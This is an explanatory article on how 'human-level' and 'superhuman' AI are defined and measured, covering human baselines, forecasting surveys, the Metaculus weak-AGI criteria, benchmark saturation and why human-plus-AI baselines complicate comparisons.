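# Moving benchmarks for human-level and superhuman AI: why fixed task lists go out of date and how human baselines should be revised

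## What "human-level" and "superhuman" compare

In artificial intelligence (AI), a "human-level" system performs about as well as people do, and a "superhuman" one performs better. The comparison may cover a single task, such as playing chess, or nearly everything people do with their minds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in detail. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all of them. How well a system performs is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noted in September 2026 that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text) were general but barely articulate.

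People who forecast when AI will reach these levels need a way to check later who was right. One tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. An outsider can learn little from a score on it without a human baseline, which is the human performance used to judge whether the AI's score is high or low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on such a baseline when it states that leading models exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond.

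A forecasting question is about a future event, and its resolution criteria are the written conditions for settling it afterwards. For one question in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), respondents predicted the best normalized score that any system would reach by 31 December 2025 on the original seven tasks in RE-Bench. These tasks are open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The question can be settled from the scores and the dates they were achieved.

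"Better than humans" is not yet a question of this kind.

### What the comparison leaves open

Suppose a company has a twenty-page supply contract in French and needs it in English. An AI system translates it in two minutes for a dollar and makes three errors that would change a party's obligations. A professional legal translator with her usual terminology database takes three days, charges $1,500 and makes two such errors. These numbers are invented, but in real comparisons too, whether the AI translates contracts "better than humans" depends on seven choices, any one of which can change the answer.

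| Open choice | The AI is ahead | The AI is not ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Which humans | A fluent amateur, who makes twelve errors | The professional, who makes two |
| Which tools | The professional with only a printed dictionary, who makes four errors | The professional with her database, who makes two |
| How much time | One hour, in which the professional finishes one page | Three days |
| What cost | A budget of $100, which does not buy the professional's work | Any budget, because a lawsuit over one error would cost more than her fee |
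| What date | A professional in 1990 with the tools of that year, who makes four errors | A professional in 2026 who corrects an AI draft and leaves one error |
| Which tasks | Turning the French text into English | The whole job, which includes phoning the client about a clause with two meanings |
| By how much | Any lead counts, and three errors beat the four of the professional with a dictionary | The AI must at least halve the human's errors |

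The rows are not fully independent. Changing the date from 1990 to 2026 matters here only because the translator's tools changed, and extra time usually costs extra money. Counting errors is also only one way to judge the translation, and a client might care more about whether it reads like a contract an English lawyer would draft.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares AI with a fluent amateur in its question on translating text. Other questions in its list of 39 tasks compare AI with a novice at Atari games or a professional game tester. None of these comparisons is wrong, but a reader who sees only "AI beats humans at translation" will probably picture someone other than a fluent amateur.

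Published human baselines vary just as much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares human and AI results on six benchmarks. For the diagnosis of difficult medical cases, the human baseline comes from generalist physicians who could not search for information, as most physicians would on a hard case. For a set of office tasks and a set of household tasks for robots, the human baseline is an assumed 100%, because people routinely do such things, but a real office worker would surely fail some of the tasks on some days. The results rightly come with a note that scores are not comparable from one benchmark to the next.

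Public statements tend to specify only one or two of the choices. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to slow AI development if need be. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, added that AI would soon "exceed even the best people on almost every metric of intelligence". Zhao specified which humans he meant and roughly how broad the comparison was, but not whether those people may use AI themselves, how much time they get, or whether a narrow lead is enough.

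### Verbal definitions from 1965 to 2016

The most frequently quoted definitions also settle some of these choices, but rarely the same ones. The earliest comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His human baseline is the cleverest individual at each activity, the range is all intellectual activities, and the margin is large but unquantified. He chose such a high baseline to argue that the machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A baseline such as the average person would not have supported that argument, because the average person cannot design computers.

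In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition is now in common use. "Virtually" allows for a few exceptions. "Humans" is less specific than Good's "any man however clever", since it could mean typical people, the best people, or people working together.

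Bostrom had already met this problem in 2012 and 2013, when he and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled four groups of AI experts and received 170 responses. They wanted to avoid the phrase "human-level" because it was elusive and provoked resistance (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most working people are employed. Their question about superintelligence described a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. This is stricter than the 2014 definition about which humans the machine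 must surpass, but less strict about the range of activities in which it must surpass them.

Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a finer scale for grading a machine's performance within one domain, meaning one class of problems. An infrahuman (or subhuman) machine does worse than most humans. A par-human machine does about as well as most humans, better in some places and worse in others. A weakly superhuman machine beats every human most of the time and most humans every time. A strongly superhuman machine beats all humans by a significant margin. The top grade is optimal performance, which nothing could improve on.

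The ladder is useful because it separates how many humans the machine beats from how reliably and by how much it beats them. It also applies to each domain separately, so one system can be on different rungs for chess and for translating contracts. But "most humans" is a strange baseline for a skilled task. Most people on Earth do not read both French and English, so even a bad translation program translates the contract better than most humans. The rungs also set no conditions on tools, time, cost or date.

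The optimal rung is there because of games like tic-tac-toe. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, so no machine can beat a competent human at it, and "strongly superhuman" tic-tac-toe cannot exist. Yudkowsky therefore requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. Taken literally, Good's definition could not be met by any machine, because none can surpass a competent human at tic-tac-toe, while Bostrom's "virtually all" allows the exception. Yudkowsky adds that in a real-world game it badly wanted to win, a superintelligence might sabotage the other player, and so could still be superhuman. The ceiling therefore depends on what counts as part of the task. Contract translation has a ceiling as well, since if the best human translator leaves one error, a machine can beat her by at most one. Such ceilings are a problem for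 definitions that demand a large gap between AI and humans.

### 2047 or 2116

The survey by Grace and colleagues is the best evidence that such differences in wording affect even experts' rough guesses. Its results are now dated, because the 2,778 researchers gave their views in October 2023, two years before the paper appeared in a journal.

The survey contained two descriptions of AI that outperforms humans at everything. The first used Müller and Bostrom's label, "high-level machine intelligence", for a much more demanding idea, that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" here means without human help, whereas in debates about baselines an unaided human is usually a person without AI help. The second, "full automation of labor", required that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than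 human workers. In both cases, respondents were instructed to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what society adopts.

For all tasks, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. For all occupations it reached 50% in 2116.

The gap is odd because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, or be close to it. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 editions. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they mention a framing effect and two differences between the questions. Only the task version asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation version came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.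 Respondents also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. It seems plausible that someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate gives a later date, but nobody has shown that this explains a gap of seventy years.

The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which cross 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a large gap in the raw answers too, so the averaging does not explain it either. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. He preferred to merge the two questions into one estimate, which reaches 50% in 2073. He also found that other publications had reported the task figure far more widely than the occupation figure, so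 the "expert forecast" most readers saw was the earlier of the two.

Forecasts also depended on the question's format and on who answered. On the task question, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different group, largely people early in AI careers, half of whom expected machines to meet the same "every task" definition by 2030.

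The survey has a newer edition, but its results do not seem to be public. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of 31 October 2025 that the team had run the survey again in 2024 and that results were "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog still listed none in May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) therefore treats the 2023 figures as the latest from a large survey of experts. Those figures predate most of what current systems can do, so 2047 is not a reliable guide to what AI researchers think today.

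### Checkable criteria and relevant ones

Specifying the humans, tools, hours and date makes a comparison easier to settle, but the more exact a criterion is, the further it tends to be from what people wanted to know. For example, the RE-Bench question is easy to settle, but hardly anyone cares about its seven machine-learning problems except as evidence of whether AI can take over AI research.

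*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) directly forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which it places at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AIs. This definition specifies which humans to compare against and what tools they have, and it concerns something important. But no company is likely to face that choice, so someone would have to guess what the company would prefer.

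One example of a vague forecast is "AGI 2027", the last of nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it without a definition. Benaich grades his own predictions strictly every year. Of the previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he held those with several conditions to all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. Lee contrasts it with the forecast of a panel of experts and skilled forecasters convened by the Forecasting Research Institute. For that panel, AGI means AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost, and its median date is 2050. Without Benaich's definition, we can't tell whether the 23-year gap reflects a disagreement about the future or only about what "AGI" means.

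People keep using vague terms because they still refer to what matters. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Musser found that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions, and that today's systems still lack essential faculties by others. More test results would not end that dispute, because the parties mostly disagree about what the results would have to show. By contrast, Todd (2026) had attached numbers to his forecasts for the end of 2026, so he could report in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had been too slow.

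The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to make vague descriptions checkable by having people judge them. It wrote broad scenarios for 2030 and asked forecasters to predict what share of the panel will pick each one as the best match at the end of that year. In the fastest scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. The institute reported the average answer for this scenario as a 23% chance that it happens. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that a predicted share of votes is not the same as a probability. A forecaster who is certain that 23 of 100 panelists will pick the scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will, though the two expect very different futures. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids a vote by writing lists of specific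 tests into its AGI questions.

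## How fixed task lists go out of date

The best known of these questions is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 18 January 2020. About 1,800 people have made forecasts on it. It resolves when someone announces a single AI system that can do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
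- Get at least 90% right on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too wide", "it" is the jug. Replace "wide" with "narrow" and "it" is the cupboard.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
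- Learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms of its first level, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The items were meant to be easy for a typical college graduate. According to The Decoder, a "single" system must have all the skills and be able to explain how it works. This "unified system" clause matters as much as any item, because without it a company could qualify by bundling a chatbot with a program trained only on the Atari game, and hardly anyone would call that bundle general.

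Metaculus has a harder companion question about the first "general" AI system. Its list includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, expertise in many fields and a complex manual task.

### Which criteria AI has met

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, shared Stefan Schubert's tally of what remained on the "weakly general" list. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the tally credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left the Atari game. The article reports on social media posts and does not document the tests themselves. It also wrongly describes the SAT criterion as 75% accuracy. The question requires a score that beats 75% of students (600 out of 800 in 2016).

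The tally is a plausible judgement of what AI can do, but it is less clear whether any system has met the conditions as written. A model trained on a large part of the web has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders usually can't check because the leading companies don't publish their training data. Whoever settles the question will have to ignore the limit on SAT exams or find someone willing to train a model without them.

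The Atari item is stricter than it looks, because an AI could complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge and still leave nine of its 24 rooms unexplored. Passing the level requires collecting three of the four keys and visiting at least 15 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

Algorithms built for this sort of game can reach every room, but slowly. One of them, Go-Explore, repeatedly returns to places it has already found and explores onward from there. In the experiments in *TopoExplore* (2026), it reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of 50 runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Besides being unable to take the SAT, Go-Explore typically used nearly twice the 100 hours allowed when it succeeded.

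General models have meanwhile finished games that seem harder. On 21 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, adds that Astra wrote all the software connecting it to the game, and that he has never won the game himself. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, Astra also completed the 3D puzzle game Portal by itself for $571 in usage fees. Neither run counts toward the Metaculus question. Astra could probably explore 24 rooms of a 1984 game too, but someone has to set up the run, count the hours and persuade Metaculus that the conditions hold.

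### The forecast moved later while AI advanced

In early 2020 the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050. It later fell to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026, as The Decoder reported at the time. It then began to move later again. The table gives subsequent medians for both questions. The March 2026 figures come from Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus page.

| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
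|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

In the twelve months to June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by more than sixteen months, even though AI improved quickly. It has since moved earlier by more than nine months, and the median for the companion question has moved earlier by more than two years.

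Few of the forecasters' own reasons are available. Longterm Wiki's copy shows the "key factors" that accompanied the question in March 2026: reliable AI agents that can carry out chains of more than 50 steps, a Chinese war against Taiwan, and delays from power-grid permits and export controls on chip technology. All of these could affect AI progress in general, but none is about the four tests.

Two people outside Metaculus did cite the tests as an obstacle. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one bettor chose "no" because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the Metaculus question "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and says the same two requirements have kept it open. Their views explain why the forecast date is late, but not why it moved.

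Some of the forecast's movement may come simply from time passing. In June 2025 the forecast put a 25% chance on dates before 20 November 2025, 50% before 7 February 2027 and 75% before 4 December 2029. Suppose someone with exactly these beliefs reached 20 November 2025, saw that the question was still open and learned nothing else. They would rule out the dates that held the first 25%. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so their new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%. If the probability is spread evenly between February 2027 and December 2029, that date falls in July 2028.

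The actual median forecast was April 2028 in March 2026 and June 2028 in June 2026. Real forecasters had plenty of other news to consider, so the close match is partly luck. But the match means the later median is weak evidence that forecasters thought AI had slowed down. If nobody runs a test, the forecast date for passing it can keep moving later while the systems improve.

The same thing seems to have happened to a smaller Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which is about learning the game in less than 30 minutes. The median forecast was 18 October 2025 in a copy from March 2025, and 29 January 2026 about two months later. By then, the date by which forecasters had given a 25% chance of success had already passed, so some of the forecast was out of date.

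### The last item decides the date

A system completes a list only when it has passed every item. If a system has an 80% chance of passing each of four items by some date, and the items are independent, its chance of completing the list by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. To have a 50% chance of completing the list, it would need about an 84% chance of passing each item.

Items are rarely independent, because a better model is usually better at most things. If four items each have an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four ranges from 20%, when no two ever fail together, to 80%, when they all succeed or fail together. So a forecaster who is confident about every item may still be unsure whether the whole list will be met.

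The "weakly general" list also depends too heavily on one item. If three items each have a 98% chance of being met and the Atari item has a 40% chance, the whole list has a 38% chance, and nearly all the doubt comes from one video game. A delay on that item would also affect another Metaculus question, on the number of months between weak AGI and superintelligence, because a later start makes the interval look shorter.

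A rule that tolerates a few failures is much less sensitive to an odd item. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would count success on any eight as strong evidence of generality. If a system has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent items, it has an 11% chance of passing all ten and a 68% chance of passing at least eight. If Metaculus had required any three of its four items, and if Schubert's tally is right, the question could have resolved before 2026. But under such a rule, a system could qualify while failing at the one thing people most wanted to test.

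### Tests that end and tests that nobody runs

The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so no chatbot can win its medals, however good it is. In September 2021, forecasters could still answer Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), and the five who did gave a median of July 2031. The question resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

The "weakly general" question is better protected, because it requires only a test of the same type. Someone still has to decide how long the conversations last, who the judges are and how many of them the system must fool. The contest's organisers used to make those decisions. Now whoever resolves the question has to make them, when everyone knows which decision would make the answer yes.

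More often, a test is still cited but nobody gives it to the systems that people are arguing about. On 10 September 2026, after Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had written that "AGI has arrived", AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These included Turing's original imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot explain. For both, the society lists Astra's results as "Prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from earlier models. The list also includes the Wozniak Coffee Test (making coffee in an unfamiliar house), the Robot Student Test (earning a degree) and the Nilsson Employment Test (doing paid human jobs). The society notes that some proposed dimensions of intelligence have not been evaluated on Astra directly.

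OpenAI did publish scores on newer benchmarks, ranging from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The independent evaluator ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and found that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). These results are more informative about Astra than another imitation game would be, but they don't settle any of the older questions. A list that requires a published pass therefore treats a test nobody has taken the same as one the system has failed.

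The comparison also raised the "unified system" problem. Within days of Huang's statement, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society points out that the abilities of several systems are not necessarily the abilities of one. That objection is right if the question is whether Astra is general. It matters less to someone who wants to know what OpenAI's systems can do together, perhaps because they worry about the effects.

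### Passing without the ability

Test designers usually pick a task because people who can do it tend to have broader abilities. A person who explores all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge has to plan, remember where the keys are and recover from mistakes, and could do the same in another game. Go-Explore gets through the rooms largely by returning to promising places an enormous number of times. This is an achievement in exploration, but it is little evidence of whether the program could do anything else, which is why the 2020 question needed its unity clause.

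Large language models raise a different problem, because they may have been trained on material from a test, which makes them look better than they are. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It cites OpenAI's finding that scores on this benchmark increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, making models look worse than they are.

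The Atari item has a version of this problem that was hard to foresee in 2020. Fans have written walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, and a language model has probably read some. If it explores the 24 rooms in ten hours because it already knows the map, it's unclear whether it has learned the game from less than 100 hours of play. Similarly, when Astra won NetHack, Kenny had given it access to the game's source code. Human players also read guides, so using outside information isn't obviously cheating, but it isn't what the Atari item's designers had in mind.

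### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A test can also go out of date while still in use, if the best scores become so high and so close together that they no longer show which system is better. Akhtar and colleagues measured how common this saturation is. They took benchmarks from 61 documents that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added some widely cited ones, and dropped those with images, unclear scoring or too little data, which left 60 text benchmarks.

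Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. This definition does not depend on human performance. Human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and a benchmark can still rank AI systems after all of them have passed the human score.

To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. On a benchmark with n questions, the uncertainty in the difference is roughly

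SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ].

They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by this uncertainty, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and compute the index e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions, the uncertainty is 4.4 percentage points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

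By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to divide by √n instead of n, as the usual formula for sampling error does. They chose the square root so that a few very large test sets would not dominate the results. With n in the example above, the uncertainty shrinks to 0.44 points and the index falls to almost zero, so the benchmark goes from highly saturated to not saturated. When they tried n on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

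The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it measures how close together the top scores are but not how high they are. Five models that all score 30% would produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to tell apart from saturation in practice. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still be too hard for current models rather than saturated.

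Several popular design features made little or no difference:

| Feature | What Akhtar and colleagues found | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the test questions private | No meaningful difference | Weak, with only 4 private benchmarks against 56 public ones |
| Free-form answers instead of multiple choice | No meaningful difference | Better, with 31 against 28 and similar ages |
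| Avoiding questions built from templates | No significant difference | Moderate, with 46 against 14 |
| Covering several languages | Less saturated, but also 16 months younger on average | Age explains most of the gap |
| Questions written or selected by experts | Less saturated at comparable ages | Suggestive, since age still complicates the comparison |
| More questions | Less saturated | Partly true by construction, because n is in the formula |

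Benchmark age was the other consistent predictor in their joint analysis, though the raw trend is modest and not statistically significant. About 55% of the benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, against 43% of those released in the previous two years. The second number seems more important for forecasting, because if a question about 2030 depends on a benchmark from 2026, there is a good chance the benchmark will stop being useful before the question resolves, even if it is brand new when the question opens.

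Expert design may only delay a benchmark's saturation. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, is one of the study's examples of a benchmark that had stayed unsaturated. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on its second version, ARC-AGI-2, to reach 96.5% before 2027.

FrontierMath also went out of date faster than almost anyone expected. In August 2025, Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks one mistake was failing to see that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects only two more points next will predict far too little progress.

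FrontierMath saturated as AI gained the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure. Todd had suspected that solving hard problems with known answers might be quite different from having new mathematical ideas, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. But OpenAI disclosed its proposed Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and by October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He also cites a December 2024 survey posted by AI Impacts, in which the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve such a problem. Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation can be good news if a test is valid, because it means that AI has mastered the task. But a benchmark with a top score of 94% has little room to show further progress, and Todd's prediction for 2030 is only three points higher, at 97%.

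### The case for keeping the list fixed

The usual defence of fixed lists is that they stop people from redefining success after seeing the results. If people could update the list or judge by its spirit, an AI company that wants to announce AGI could choose an easy definition, and a sceptic could choose a harder one each time a system passes.

The arguments over Astra give this some support. Huang gave no definition of AGI. On the other side, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop one definition of AGI and then turned to the ten tasks from his bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. The ten tasks were already on record, though, so Marcus did not have to invent a new standard for Astra. A fixed list can't prevent people from choosing among several fixed lists after the results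 are in, so they have to say in advance which list they will accept.

The Metaculus question does well on this count because its 2020 criteria can still be checked, and forecasters committed only to those criteria. Judging the question by its spirit would have been worse in at least one respect, since it could have resolved in almost any year since it opened. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* dates the resolution in spirit to 2020, citing GPT-3 and the game-playing system Agent57. These were separate systems, and GPT-3 could not process an image of an exam page. Few people today would call the pair a weakly general AI, and other forecasters would have picked GPT-4 or Astra.

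Expert judges may not solve the problem. The prediction market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 required agreement among "industry experts", and one would-be bettor rejected that rule, saying such experts are biased.

Keeping the wording fixed protects forecasters from a change in the rules, but it doesn't keep the forecast relevant to what people want to know. The forecast that weakly general AI is likely to arrive in September 2027 is about when a system will have a documented pass on four tests, one based on a defunct contest and another on a game that AI developers have little reason to work on. Someone who reads only the date will probably conclude that today's systems are not yet even weakly general. A separate forecast for each test would have kept the 2020 criteria intact and shown which one was delaying the overall date.

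## Tests that no human can pass, and humans with better tools

Some forecasters skip ordinary tasks and name a single task that no human can do. A machine that does it must be superhuman, so there seems to be no need to specify which humans it beat or how long they had. The favourite task of this kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that people had named this result for three decades as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

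Tests like this can go out of date too. The argument has four steps:

1. A system counts as superhuman if it does X, which no human can do.
2. People chose X because humans at the time could not do it.
3. Tools and other kinds of augmentation extend what humans can do.
4. So a system that does X later need not be superior to humans.

This is obviously right for arithmetic, since nobody in 1900 could multiply two twenty-digit numbers in a second and today anyone with a phone can. It is less obvious for mathematical proof.

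### Testing the premises

The first premise equates "no human has done X" with "no human can do X". *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician published a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Masullo says it is far from ready. But if he can repair it, he will have shown that a human could pass the most famous "no human can" test.

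The second premise holds for most such tests, because whoever picks X looks at what people can do at the time. Tests of unaided memory are an exception, though few people care about that ability. They hardly depend on the date, because no one will ever recite a million random digits after hearing them once.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what stops people from doing X. If the obstacle is speed or memory, ordinary tools can remove it easily, as calculators and search engines did. The obstacle can also be the amount of work. In August 2026, for example, Claude took eleven days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the proof so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that the only mathematics humans wrote for it was a one-line statement of the goal. Mathematicians already had a proof, so a large enough team could presumably have done the same,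 given enough years.

Tasks that need insight are different. Mathematicians had more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and computers confirmed trillions of individual cases without bringing a proof much closer. Until recently, people who lacked an idea got help mostly from new theory or a cleverer colleague. Now AI can help too, so for these tasks the third premise depends largely on AI being one of the tools.

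AI can also change what people do without it. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish a tool that improves someone's own thinking from one that does the thinking for them, as a calculator does. Go players seem to have had the first kind of help. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after programs such as AlphaGo surpassed humans. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves were more often good.

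Since the judge was a Go program, some of the improvement may come from players memorising the moves such programs tend to play. Even so, the professionals had no program to consult during their games. A test that bans AI tools therefore doesn't keep the human baseline fixed, because the people taking it may have learned from AI.

The conclusion in the fourth step is correct if "humans" means people at the time of the test, with the tools they have then. But the system may still be better than the people for whom the test was designed. A machine that multiplies twenty-digit numbers in a second is still superhuman by the standard of 1900. The argument therefore applies to tests that specify neither a date nor tools, but it doesn't apply to a frozen baseline and applies only partly to a lagged one.

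### Why no AI can beat a person who may copy its answer

Suppose the human may use any tool available, including the AI under test. Write *a* for the AI's score and *h* for the best score the person can get with its help. One of her options is to hand in the AI's answer unchanged, which scores *a*. Her best option is at least as good as that, so

h ≥ a.

No AI can beat a person who is allowed to copy its answers; it can only tie. A system that could prove every open conjecture in mathematics would tie with a twelve-year-old who copied its proofs. A rolling baseline has this defect whenever "the tools then in use" include the system under test. With that baseline, a forecast that AI will surpass humans who have the best AI tools can't come true, however good AI becomes.

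There are three ways to solve this problem. One is to count time and money, because copying the AI's output takes a little of both. If the AI translates a contract in two minutes for a dollar, a translator who reads and forwards the result has spent more time and money than the AI alone. Definitions that require machines to work "better and more cheaply" can use this comparison, but whether a machine meets them then depends partly on the price of human labour.

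Another option is to bar the humans from using the system under test, or any AI. The definition by Lifland and colleagues allows the human researchers no AIs.

The third is to drop the assumption that people choose their best option.

### People override good advice

People who work with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two combined, and together they gave 370 comparisons.

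On average, humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If the better party's results followed a bell curve, the average combination would be at about the 41st percentile of those results. The combinations did better than humans alone, so some popular accounts are wrong, such as Martech Zone's claim that they did worse than "either working alone".

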